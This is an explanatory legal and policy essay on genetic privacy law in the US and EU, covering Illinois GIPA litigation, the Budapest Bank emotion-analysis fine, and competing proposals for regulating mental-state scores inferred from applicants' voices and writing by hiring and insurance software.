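People seldom used the law for its first 25 years. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports more than 100 class actions since 2023. Many concern medical examinations for new recruits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Privacy Suits Rise as Employers Probe Medical Histories* (2024), and the defendants have included United Airlines and Union Pacific.

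Bloomberg Law's *Hospital Sisters Health System Must Face Genetic-Privacy Lawsuit* (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that a hospital group asked applicants about family histories of heart disease, asthma or psychological conditions. The judge let the suit proceed. Judges disagree about how broadly to define genetic information, as another judge acknowledged in a case reported in Bloomberg Law's *Service Sanitation Job Applicant Can Pursue Genetic Privacy Suit* (2025).

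### How AbbVie won

Employers can still win these cases. Daniel Henry had to undergo a medical screening before he started work at the drug company AbbVie. AbbVie used a contractor, Premise Health, whose questionnaire had a section on family history but included an instruction not to provide any. He left the section blank, but he said nurses then asked him aloud about his family.

*AbbVie Defeats Genetic Privacy Class Action* (Maatman, Zmick and Ryan, 2026) describes AbbVie's three defences from the viewpoint of lawyers who defend employers. AbbVie first argued that the contractor, not AbbVie, had asked the questions. The judge rejected this because AbbVie should have told the contractor not to ask. AbbVie then argued that any request was inadvertent, given the warning on the form. The judge accepted this for the form but not for the nurses' spoken questions.

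The third defence succeeded. GIPA forbids an employer to request genetic information only when the request is made "as a condition of employment" or of a job application. Henry had to attend the screening, but workers could complete it while declining parts of it, so answering the question was not a condition of getting the job. GINA has no such limit, so an employer violates it just by asking for the information.

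The judge's first ruling would help people scored by software. If a mental-state law adopted the same rule, an employer could blame its vendor for producing mood scores only if it had told the vendor not to. But the "condition of employment" wording would defeat most claims about secret scoring, because an employer may require a recorded interview without requiring the applicant to supply a mood score. The software creates the score afterwards.

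### Life insurers escape

By mid-November 2023, customers had sued three life insurers under GIPA for asking about family history, according to ThinkAdvisor's *MassMutual, PacLife and State Farm Face Genetic Privacy Suits* (2023). The law bars "an insurer" from using protected genetic information for "underwriting purposes", and the customers argued that the ban covers life insurers.

In *Reynolds v. State Farm Insurance Co* (2025), the Appellate Court of Illinois ruled that this ban covers only health insurance. The statute's definition of underwriting mentions deductibles and pre-existing conditions, and ends with "other activities" related to health insurance contracts. The court reasoned that "other" made sense only if everything before it also concerned health insurance. Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Rules That State Privacy Laws Do Not Apply to Life* (2025) reports that a federal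 court in Illinois had already ruled for Prudential in a similar case.

The Illinois court found a second reason to dismiss the case. Legislators had borrowed the definition of protected health information from federal privacy rules, and that definition covers information that a health care provider, health plan, employer or data clearinghouse creates or receives. State Farm was none of these. A mental-state law that used the same definition could fail to cover both a disability insurer and the vendor that sold it a score.

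The judges complained about the law's "turgid prose", which had taken up hundreds of hours of the parties' time. They recommended that legislators say explicitly what a law does not cover, as Kansas does for life, disability and long-term care insurance. A legislature that wants to bind those insurers could avoid the same dispute by naming them in the ban.

### What Illinois legislators have changed

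Some members of the Illinois General Assembly have tried to extend GIPA to life insurance. *HB2534* (2025) would have let life insurers consider a genetic test only if the applicant volunteered it and the result was favourable. *SB0250* (2025) proposed to cover long-term care insurers as well. Others have introduced bills to confirm that the underwriting ban applies only to accident and health insurance.

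A January 2026 bill came closest to covering inferred mental states. According to LegiScan's *IL SB2994* (2026), it would have restricted insurers' and employers' use of "neurotechnology data" under the same law, and so presumably with the same damages, but it died in committee.

The biomarker amendment passed in July 2026, but it does not cover vendors of "voice biomarkers", which are drawn from recordings. The amendment defines a biomarker broadly, as a characteristic that indicates a normal or disease process. However, Covington's *Illinois Expands Genetic Privacy Law to Biomarkers* (2026) quotes the definition of biomarker testing, which is limited to analysing a patient's "tissue, blood, or fluid biospecimen". An applicant whose voice suggests depression therefore cannot use the amendment to collect $2,500.

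### Budapest Bank

A European regulator has punished Budapest Bank for secretly using AI software to analyse emotions in recorded customer-service calls. The software searched for keywords, estimated each caller's emotional state and ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back first. The bank said it wanted to check service quality, prevent complaints and keep its customers.

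Customers had little chance of finding out about the voice analysis, because the bank's privacy notice described its purposes in general terms and gave no real information about it. The bank relied on its own legitimate interests and did not ask for consent. It had assessed the risks beforehand and recognised that they were high, but had not identified an adequate way to reduce them.

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles in its treatment of customers and staff, whose voices were on the same recordings. It fined the bank 250 million forints, about €670,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority wanted the bank to weigh its employees' interests separately from its customers', because employees are subordinate to the bank and therefore more vulnerable. EU legislators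 later gave a similar reason for banning emotion inference at work.

The case is encouraging for people who do not know that a company has scored them, because the regulator could demand the bank's documents and did not need customers to prove how the software worked. It also took place under a general data protection law, four years after that law came into force and before the EU had banned any such practice by name. But the bank had documented what it was doing, whereas a manager who pastes a transcript into a chatbot and asks about the speaker's mood might leave no risk assessment for a regulator to read.

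The AI Act allows much larger fines. A company that breaks Article 5, which contains the ban on inferring emotions at work, can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. These penalties have applied since August 2025, but they depend on national authorities to enforce them, and the EU said one reason it postponed the Act's high-risk rules was that authorities were not ready. The Act lets anyone complain to an authority but does not entitle them to damages. A worker seeking damages would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right to compensation.

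### What the low numbers mean

Eight federal suits in ten years could mean that GINA deters employers, that employers never had much interest in genes, or that workers do not see the violations.

There is some evidence that the law has deterred employers, who apparently changed their forms because of it. The questionnaire in the AbbVie case included an instruction not to disclose genetic information, as the EEOC's rules encourage. If Henry is right, though, the nurses asked for that information anyway.

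Lack of interest in genetic test results probably explains the rarity of genetic discrimination better than deterrence does. There was little evidence of such discrimination before 2008, so a law passed that year cannot have made it rare. An employer would need a sample or a medical record to get the results, and most are poor predictors of whether someone will do a job well over the next few years.

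On family history, by contrast, the Illinois suits allege that large companies were still asking about relatives' illnesses more than a decade after GINA banned the practice. Illinois has about 4 per cent of the US population, yet it produced more than 100 class actions in about two years, once lawyers noticed the fixed damages. Companies had probably been asking these questions for years before 2023, but few people had a reason to sue.

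The surge in Illinois claims is better evidence that employers ask for genetic information carelessly than that they base decisions on it, and it does not prove widespread discrimination. Most of the claims are unproven, and fixed damages also attract weak ones. An employer can break the law just by using an old form, even if it doesn't care about the answers.

Secret inference is not much like either situation. Unlike genetic testing, it needs no sample, and employers have an obvious interest in a cheap score that is supposed to predict who will cope with stress. The person also has no way to notice it, as they would a question about their father. Nearly every worker who has won under GINA knew about the request, because someone had handed them a form or a swab, whereas the applicant whom a vendor scored as "emotionally unstable" saw only an interview and a rejection.

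Legislators could therefore learn very little from a small number of complaints under a mental-state law. In the first years, complaints might be rare because few employers or insurers had bought the software, since there is little public evidence of its use in hiring or underwriting. Later, complaints could stay rare even as use became common. To tell the difference, officials would have to inspect the records of employers, insurers and vendors without waiting for a complaint.

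### How large a penalty needs to be

| Law | Who can enforce it | Main financial penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GINA, Title II | EEOC; workers, after filing a charge | Lost pay, plus other damages capped at $50,000 to $300,000 per worker |
| Illinois GIPA | Anyone aggrieved | $2,500 or $15,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater |
| California AB 1883 | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors; possibly employees on the state's behalf | Up to $500 per violation |
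| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| GDPR | Data protection authorities; individuals, for compensation | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |

The harder a violation is to detect, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. Suppose an employer cares only about money and expects to gain $100 for each worker whose emotions it scores. The law deters this employer if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than $100. With California's $500 penalty, the chance of being caught must be above 20 per cent. With the Illinois damages, it must be above 4 per cent for a negligent violation and 0.7 per cent for an intentional one.

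For secret scoring, a 20 per cent chance seems optimistic. The Labor Commissioner's office mainly handles wage disputes, in which workers can check their own payslips. Many employers will obey the law anyway, to avoid bad publicity or simply because it is the law, but California's penalty is weakest against those most willing to take a risk.

The amount an employer owes depends on how courts count violations. An employer that scores one employee's calls on 250 working days might owe $500 if the court counts a single violation, or $125,000 if it counts one per day. The same question arose under Illinois's separate law on biometric data such as fingerprints. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that a company could break that law every time an employee scanned a finger, which exposed one restaurant chain to possible damages of billions of dollars. Legislators changed the law the following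 year so that each person could recover only once.

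## Proposed rules for inferred mental states, compared on one case

In the applicant's case, a vendor used a cover letter and recorded interview answers to score the applicant as "emotionally unstable", and an employer and a disability insurer both secretly acted on that score. Legal scholars have proposed several rules that could apply to such a score, although most were thinking mainly about other kinds of data.

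### A wider ban on asking

Areheart and Roberts concede that GINA may not have calmed people's fears about genetic testing, but argue that it works well as a privacy law. They would apply its ban on requesting, requiring or purchasing information to other facts about employees. When they wrote in 2019, Hitachi was marketing a "happiness meter" that estimated workers' moods from their movements, and Veriato offered to scan emails for changes in how employees felt.

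The proposed ban has two versions. One would add it to existing discrimination laws, so that employers could not buy information about a protected status such as disability or pregnancy. The other would protect sensitive information whether or not it concerns such a status. Legislators could define that information by its subject, such as medical treatment, or by its source, such as social media and fitness trackers. They could also forbid employers to seek any information the business does not need.

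The applicant's protection would depend on which version legislators chose. A ban tied to disability would cover the score only if "emotionally unstable" counts as information about a disability. A ban on using certain sources would not cover the letter or the recording, because employers need to be able to ask for both. Under a test of business need, the employer could argue that emotional stability matters in almost any job. The purchase would clearly be illegal only if the law listed mental states as a protected subject. None of these versions would bind the disability insurer, because the proposal addresses employment.

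Areheart and Roberts also ask whether laws like GINA will become obsolete once employers can infer sensitive facts from innocuous data. They propose protecting sensitive information of every kind. That would help when an employer buys a finished score, but not when it scores its own recordings. Protecting the recordings would stop employers from keeping recorded interviews, so a ban on generating scores would work better.

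Employers might object that accurate information helps them make better decisions. Areheart and Roberts reply that discrimination law has never allowed every decision that saves money. The ADA, for example, makes employers pay for reasonable accommodations for disabled workers.

### Illnesses that people do not have yet

Hoffman would instead extend disability law. The ADA already protects people whose employer regards them as having an impairment, and Hoffman would add those who "are perceived as likely to develop physical or mental impairments in the future". The law would then treat AI forecasts of illness more like genetic risks, which GINA already covers.

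Hoffman would also widen HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which mainly binds health care providers, health plans and their contractors. The law would cover anyone who analyses or stores health information for gain, and health information would include predictions. A vendor would then need a person's consent to sell a prediction about them and, on request, would have to tell them who had received it. People could sue over violations.

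The change to the ADA would help the applicant if the employer took "emotionally unstable" as a warning of future depression, but not if the employer just expected an unpleasant colleague. The applicant would also need evidence of what the employer believed.

If the score counted as health information, the HIPAA changes would do more to protect the applicant from the insurer, because the vendor could not sell the score without the applicant's consent. But the insurer could refuse to consider anyone who did not consent. It could still charge applicants more if they did consent, because the ADA's exemption for underwriting would remain.

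Almost everyone is likely to develop some impairment eventually, so the new ADA category would include nearly the whole workforce. This breadth is a less serious problem than it sounds, because a worker would still have to show that the employer acted on the prediction. A bigger problem is that vendors could avoid the amended law by selling descriptions of temperament instead of forecasts of illness.

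Hoffman also recommends that outside experts check predictive models on real patients, preferably at several sites. The Food and Drug Administration could not require this for hiring software, because it regulates only algorithms used for medical care.

### A list of approved factors

Prince and Schwarcz consider a rule under which companies could use only factors on an approved list. If the list for disability insurance contained only age, occupation, the amount of cover and diagnosed illnesses, the insurer could not use the applicant's score, whether it described an illness or a temperament. The rule would also make AI nearly useless for pricing, since ordinary statistics can handle so few factors just as well.

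Including diagnosed illnesses would limit adverse selection, but people with a diagnosis of depression would still pay more. Insurers would also lose factors unrelated to mental health. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that most other types of insurance are important enough to society to justify such a large change.

They also doubt that the approach would suit hiring. If an employer could consider only qualifications, experience and a skills test, it would have to ignore an interviewer's impression that the applicant was rude, as well as a bad score from an AI system.

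Prince and Schwarcz's milder option, requiring a plausible causal explanation for each factor, would exclude fewer factors. In their example, a life insurer's software analyses photographs of applicants. The insurer could plausibly explain charging people with baggy eyes more, because lack of sleep may shorten life, but could not plausibly explain charging people with a certain hairstyle more. The applicant's score would probably pass this test, because the insurer could say that unstable people are more likely to become depressed and that depression stops people from working.

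### Laws about brain data

According to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, Kostiuk's *After GINA, NINA?* (2012) argued that US law did not adequately protect neurological information and proposed a Neurological Information Non-discrimination Act, modelled on GINA. Employers could save money by using genetic information to avoid hiring people likely to take sick leave, and would have the same motive to use brain data.

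Some legislators have since added brain data to genetic privacy laws. Privacy Daily's *Montana Could Soon Be 3rd State with Neural Data Privacy Law* (2025) reports that Montana's House voted 99 to 0 to do so, and its Senate voted 49 to 1. A federal bill, the MIND Act, would order a study of neural and related data and a set of recommended rules, according to Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act*.

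The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2994* (2026), which died in committee, would have forbidden employers to purchase neurotechnology data about a person as a condition of employment, or to reject anyone because of such data. Its definition of that data excluded information about the physical effects of brain activity, such as breathing rate and pupil dilation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2994* (2026), which the bill's sponsor proposed in March 2026, would have deleted that exclusion. The definition would still have included data "associated with neural activity", so an applicant could have argued that it covered speech. But almost everything a person does is associated with neural activity, so a court would have had to find some other limit.

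A law about brain data would do little for the applicant, because the vendor analyzed only a voice and a letter. Kostiuk's proposal would help only if "neurological information" included conclusions drawn from speech or writing. If the proposal followed GINA closely, it also would not cover disability insurers.

There are good reasons to give brain data extra protection. Some sensors are invasive, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill noted that people who use neurotechnology cannot choose which information to disclose. Job applicants can choose their words, but they have almost as little control over what software infers from the sound of their voices.

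### Regulating the inference itself

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. The recommendation is not binding (UN News, 2025). It covers brain data and other data from which someone could infer a mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and the skin's electrical conductance.

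The recommendation asks governments to consider treating all these data as sensitive. It also addresses companies that require people to hand over such data to get goods or services. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that the recommendation warns against monitoring employees' mental activity without their explicit consent. But a job applicant may not feel free to refuse, so consent would be weak protection.

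Horiuchi's scheme, published in August 2026, takes two main ideas from the recommendation: the same principles should apply whatever data an inference comes from, and regulation should become stricter as the risk grows. It adds what the recommendation lacks, including a test for what the law covers and duties for particular companies.

The test, or trigger, has three elements:

1. Technology produces or materially shapes a score, label, alert or similar output.
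2. Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels or tends to behave.
3. The output is linked to an identifiable person, or someone could reasonably link it to one.

This rule is source-neutral, so it treats voice, text and brain signals alike. It applies even if the output is wrong or nobody has used it yet, and whatever the vendor calls it. It does not cover a recruiter's own impression that an applicant seems nervous. It also would not cover a chatbot's record of someone's conversations, unless software turned the record into something like a depression or personality profile.

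Horiuchi then asks seven questions in order, which in simplified form are:

1. Does the trigger apply?
2. Does a system use the inference to intervene in the person's body, treatment, communication or important choices without their consent, and with no independent human decision in between?
3. Is the inference or its use hidden from the person?
4. Does anyone use it for a major decision, such as one about a job or insurance?
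5. Would the person lose something important by refusing, with no equivalent alternative?
6. Is there a special risk, such as an invasive sensor, continuous monitoring or a vulnerable person?
7. Could an intervention go wrong and cause serious harm that is hard to reverse?

An example for the second question is an implant that changes how it stimulates the brain whenever software infers a low mood. If the person has not validly agreed to such an intervention, it is presumptively prohibited, meaning it is banned unless the company can justify an exception.

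The other route to a ban has three conditions. The practice must be secret (question 3) or hard to refuse (question 5). It must also concern a "core attribute", such as mental health, religion or a highly sensitive personality trait. Someone must use the practice either to make a major decision (question 4) or to manipulate the person by exploiting a weakness.

Practices that are not banned fall into one of three tiers:

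| Result | When it applies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presumptively prohibited | Question 2, or the three conditions above | Stop, unless the company proves legal authority and necessity, among other things |
| Tier 3 | Yes to question 4, 5 or 7 | Test the score for its actual use; for major decisions, disclose the score's role and provide a human reviewer who can depart from it |
| Tier 2 | Yes to question 6 only | Get explicit consent; test accuracy across different groups; limit reuse |
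| Tier 1 | All other covered uses | Explain the score and its limits; allow deletion; by default, do not share it |

The duties accumulate, so a company in Tier 3 also has those of the lower tiers.

### Secret and disclosed scores

In Horiuchi's example, an employer's use of a score falls into Tier 3 whether the score comes from text or from brain signals. But Horiuchi does not say that the employer in that example kept the score secret. In the applicant's case, both companies kept the score secret and used it for a major decision. Both uses are presumptively prohibited if "emotionally unstable" is a core attribute. It probably is, because it suggests a mental vulnerability, but Horiuchi does not count every personality estimate as a core attribute.

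Telling the applicant about the score might not make the scoring lawful. If the employer required a scored interview and offered no other way to apply, the applicant could refuse only by withdrawing. The answer to question 5 would then probably be "yes", and the same ban would apply. The employer could stay in Tier 3 by disclosing the score and offering an equally good interview without scoring.

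An insurer could do the same. If it offered no policy without scoring, the answer to question 5 could depend on what its competitors did. An applicant who refuses to be scored can go elsewhere if only one insurer uses the software, but not if they all do. An insurer's lawful practice could therefore become presumptively prohibited once its competitors adopted it too.

The scheme also binds the vendor, both when it creates the score and when it passes the score on. In the applicant's case, the vendor sold an interview score to an insurer that had not conducted the interview. The vendor would have to record how it produced the score and what setting the score was intended for. The insurer could not assume that software tested on job interviews also predicted disability claims.

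However, Tier 3 would not stop an insurer from charging more because of an accurate score, as long as it told applicants, tested the software and offered a proper review.

The scheme also does little about proxies, such as phone-use logs that an insurer's model converts directly into a price. Correlation with a mental state is not enough to bring a variable under the trigger.

Nobody has tested whether the scheme would reduce errors or abuse, and Horiuchi describes its thresholds as provisional. Terms like "substantial disadvantage" require judgment, and a company classifying its own product would have a reason to choose the lowest tier. Horiuchi accepts that a country without competent reviewers should not authorise riskier practices just because the scheme provides for them.

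### The results for the job and the insurance

If legislators adopted each proposal as described, the results for the applicant would be roughly as follows:

| Proposal | The job | The disability policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areheart and Roberts: ban on acquiring sensitive employee information | Buying the score is illegal if mental states are a protected subject | Not covered |
| Hoffman: protection against predicted illness | Rejection is illegal if the employer expected a future illness | Sale needs consent if the score is health information; higher premium still allowed |
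| Prince and Schwarcz: approved factors only | Probably unsuitable for hiring | Insurer may not use the score |
| Kostiuk: a GINA for neurological information | Covered only if the definition includes inferences from voice and text | Probably not covered if it follows GINA |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Data treated as sensitive, but only if governments act on it | Same as for the job |
| Horiuchi: source-neutral trigger and tiers | Secret score presumptively prohibited if instability is a core attribute; otherwise Tier 3 | Same as for the job |

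Only the last proposal would clearly impose duties on both the employer and the insurer, whatever the score was called. But it is the most complicated, and its outcome depends on facts that the applicant may not know. The list of approved factors is the clearest proposal for the insurance but the least useful for the job.

A legislature could set different rules for insurers and employers. It could limit disability insurers to approved factors, including diagnosed illness, and forbid employers to buy or generate mental-state scores. The vendor would then have few lawful buyers for the applicant's score in either market.

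### The case against special rules

Some critics would object to any law that singles out mental states. Suppose software marks one applicant as emotionally unstable and another as likely to develop back trouble, and an employer rejects both. Neither applicant has seen the forecast, and either forecast could be wrong, so it seems arbitrary to protect only the first. Hoffman makes a similar argument against "genetic exceptionalism", the idea that genetic information needs different treatment from other health data.

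This argument is strong against a law limited to depression scores, because Hoffman's amendment would protect both applicants against forecasts of illness. It is weaker against a law that covers temperament, because the amendment would not help someone whom software classified as irritable, and disability law now offers that person little protection.

Legislators could also regulate what companies do, regardless of the kind of data they use. For example, they could ban secret scoring and require human review of important decisions, whether the score concerned moods or back problems. Horiuchi calls this the most serious alternative and agrees that such rules should take priority wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly. But rules about decisions would apply only when the insurer raised the premium, after the vendor had already created the score, stored it and sold it to a company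 that knew little about how it was made.

Another objection is that a law about "mental data" could make weak science look respectable. A personnel manager might assume that software can detect instability because Congress has passed a law about it. Horiuchi tries to avoid this by regulating claims about a person's mind without accepting them as true, and by stating that coverage does not make a score valid or admissible as evidence. That wording would help in court, but it might not stop a vendor from advertising that its product had passed the tests required for Tier 3. A ban on generating scores would avoid this problem because vendors would have nothing to advertise.

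Another objection is that existing privacy and discrimination law may be enough, in which case a new law would mostly add paperwork. Horiuchi suggests comparing the laws one duty at a time and adding only what is missing. By that test, the objection is much stronger in the EU, where the GDPR covers personal data from any source and lets people ask for their scores. US privacy law gives workers less protection. Areheart and Roberts point out that federal law lets an employer read employees' personal emails if the employees have consented, or if it reads the messages on a server after they have been sent.

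Some inferences help people. The voice software that Karlin and colleagues tested was meant to find health plan members with untreated depression. Areheart and Roberts acknowledge that monitoring can prevent accidents or reveal harassment early, and that an employer who knows about a disability can accommodate it. But even well-meant predictions can do harm. Hoffman cites a scholar's warning that if software labels patients a suicide risk, doctors might stop their useful medication or send police to their homes.

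A law can allow helpful uses by controlling who receives the score and what they do with it. Under Horiuchi's scheme, an app that tracks its owner's mood and keeps the results on the phone falls into Tier 1, and ongoing mood inference in a voluntary health programme falls into Tier 2. A disability insurer could offer its customers such a programme, but the stricter rules would apply if it used their scores to set premiums or dispute claims.
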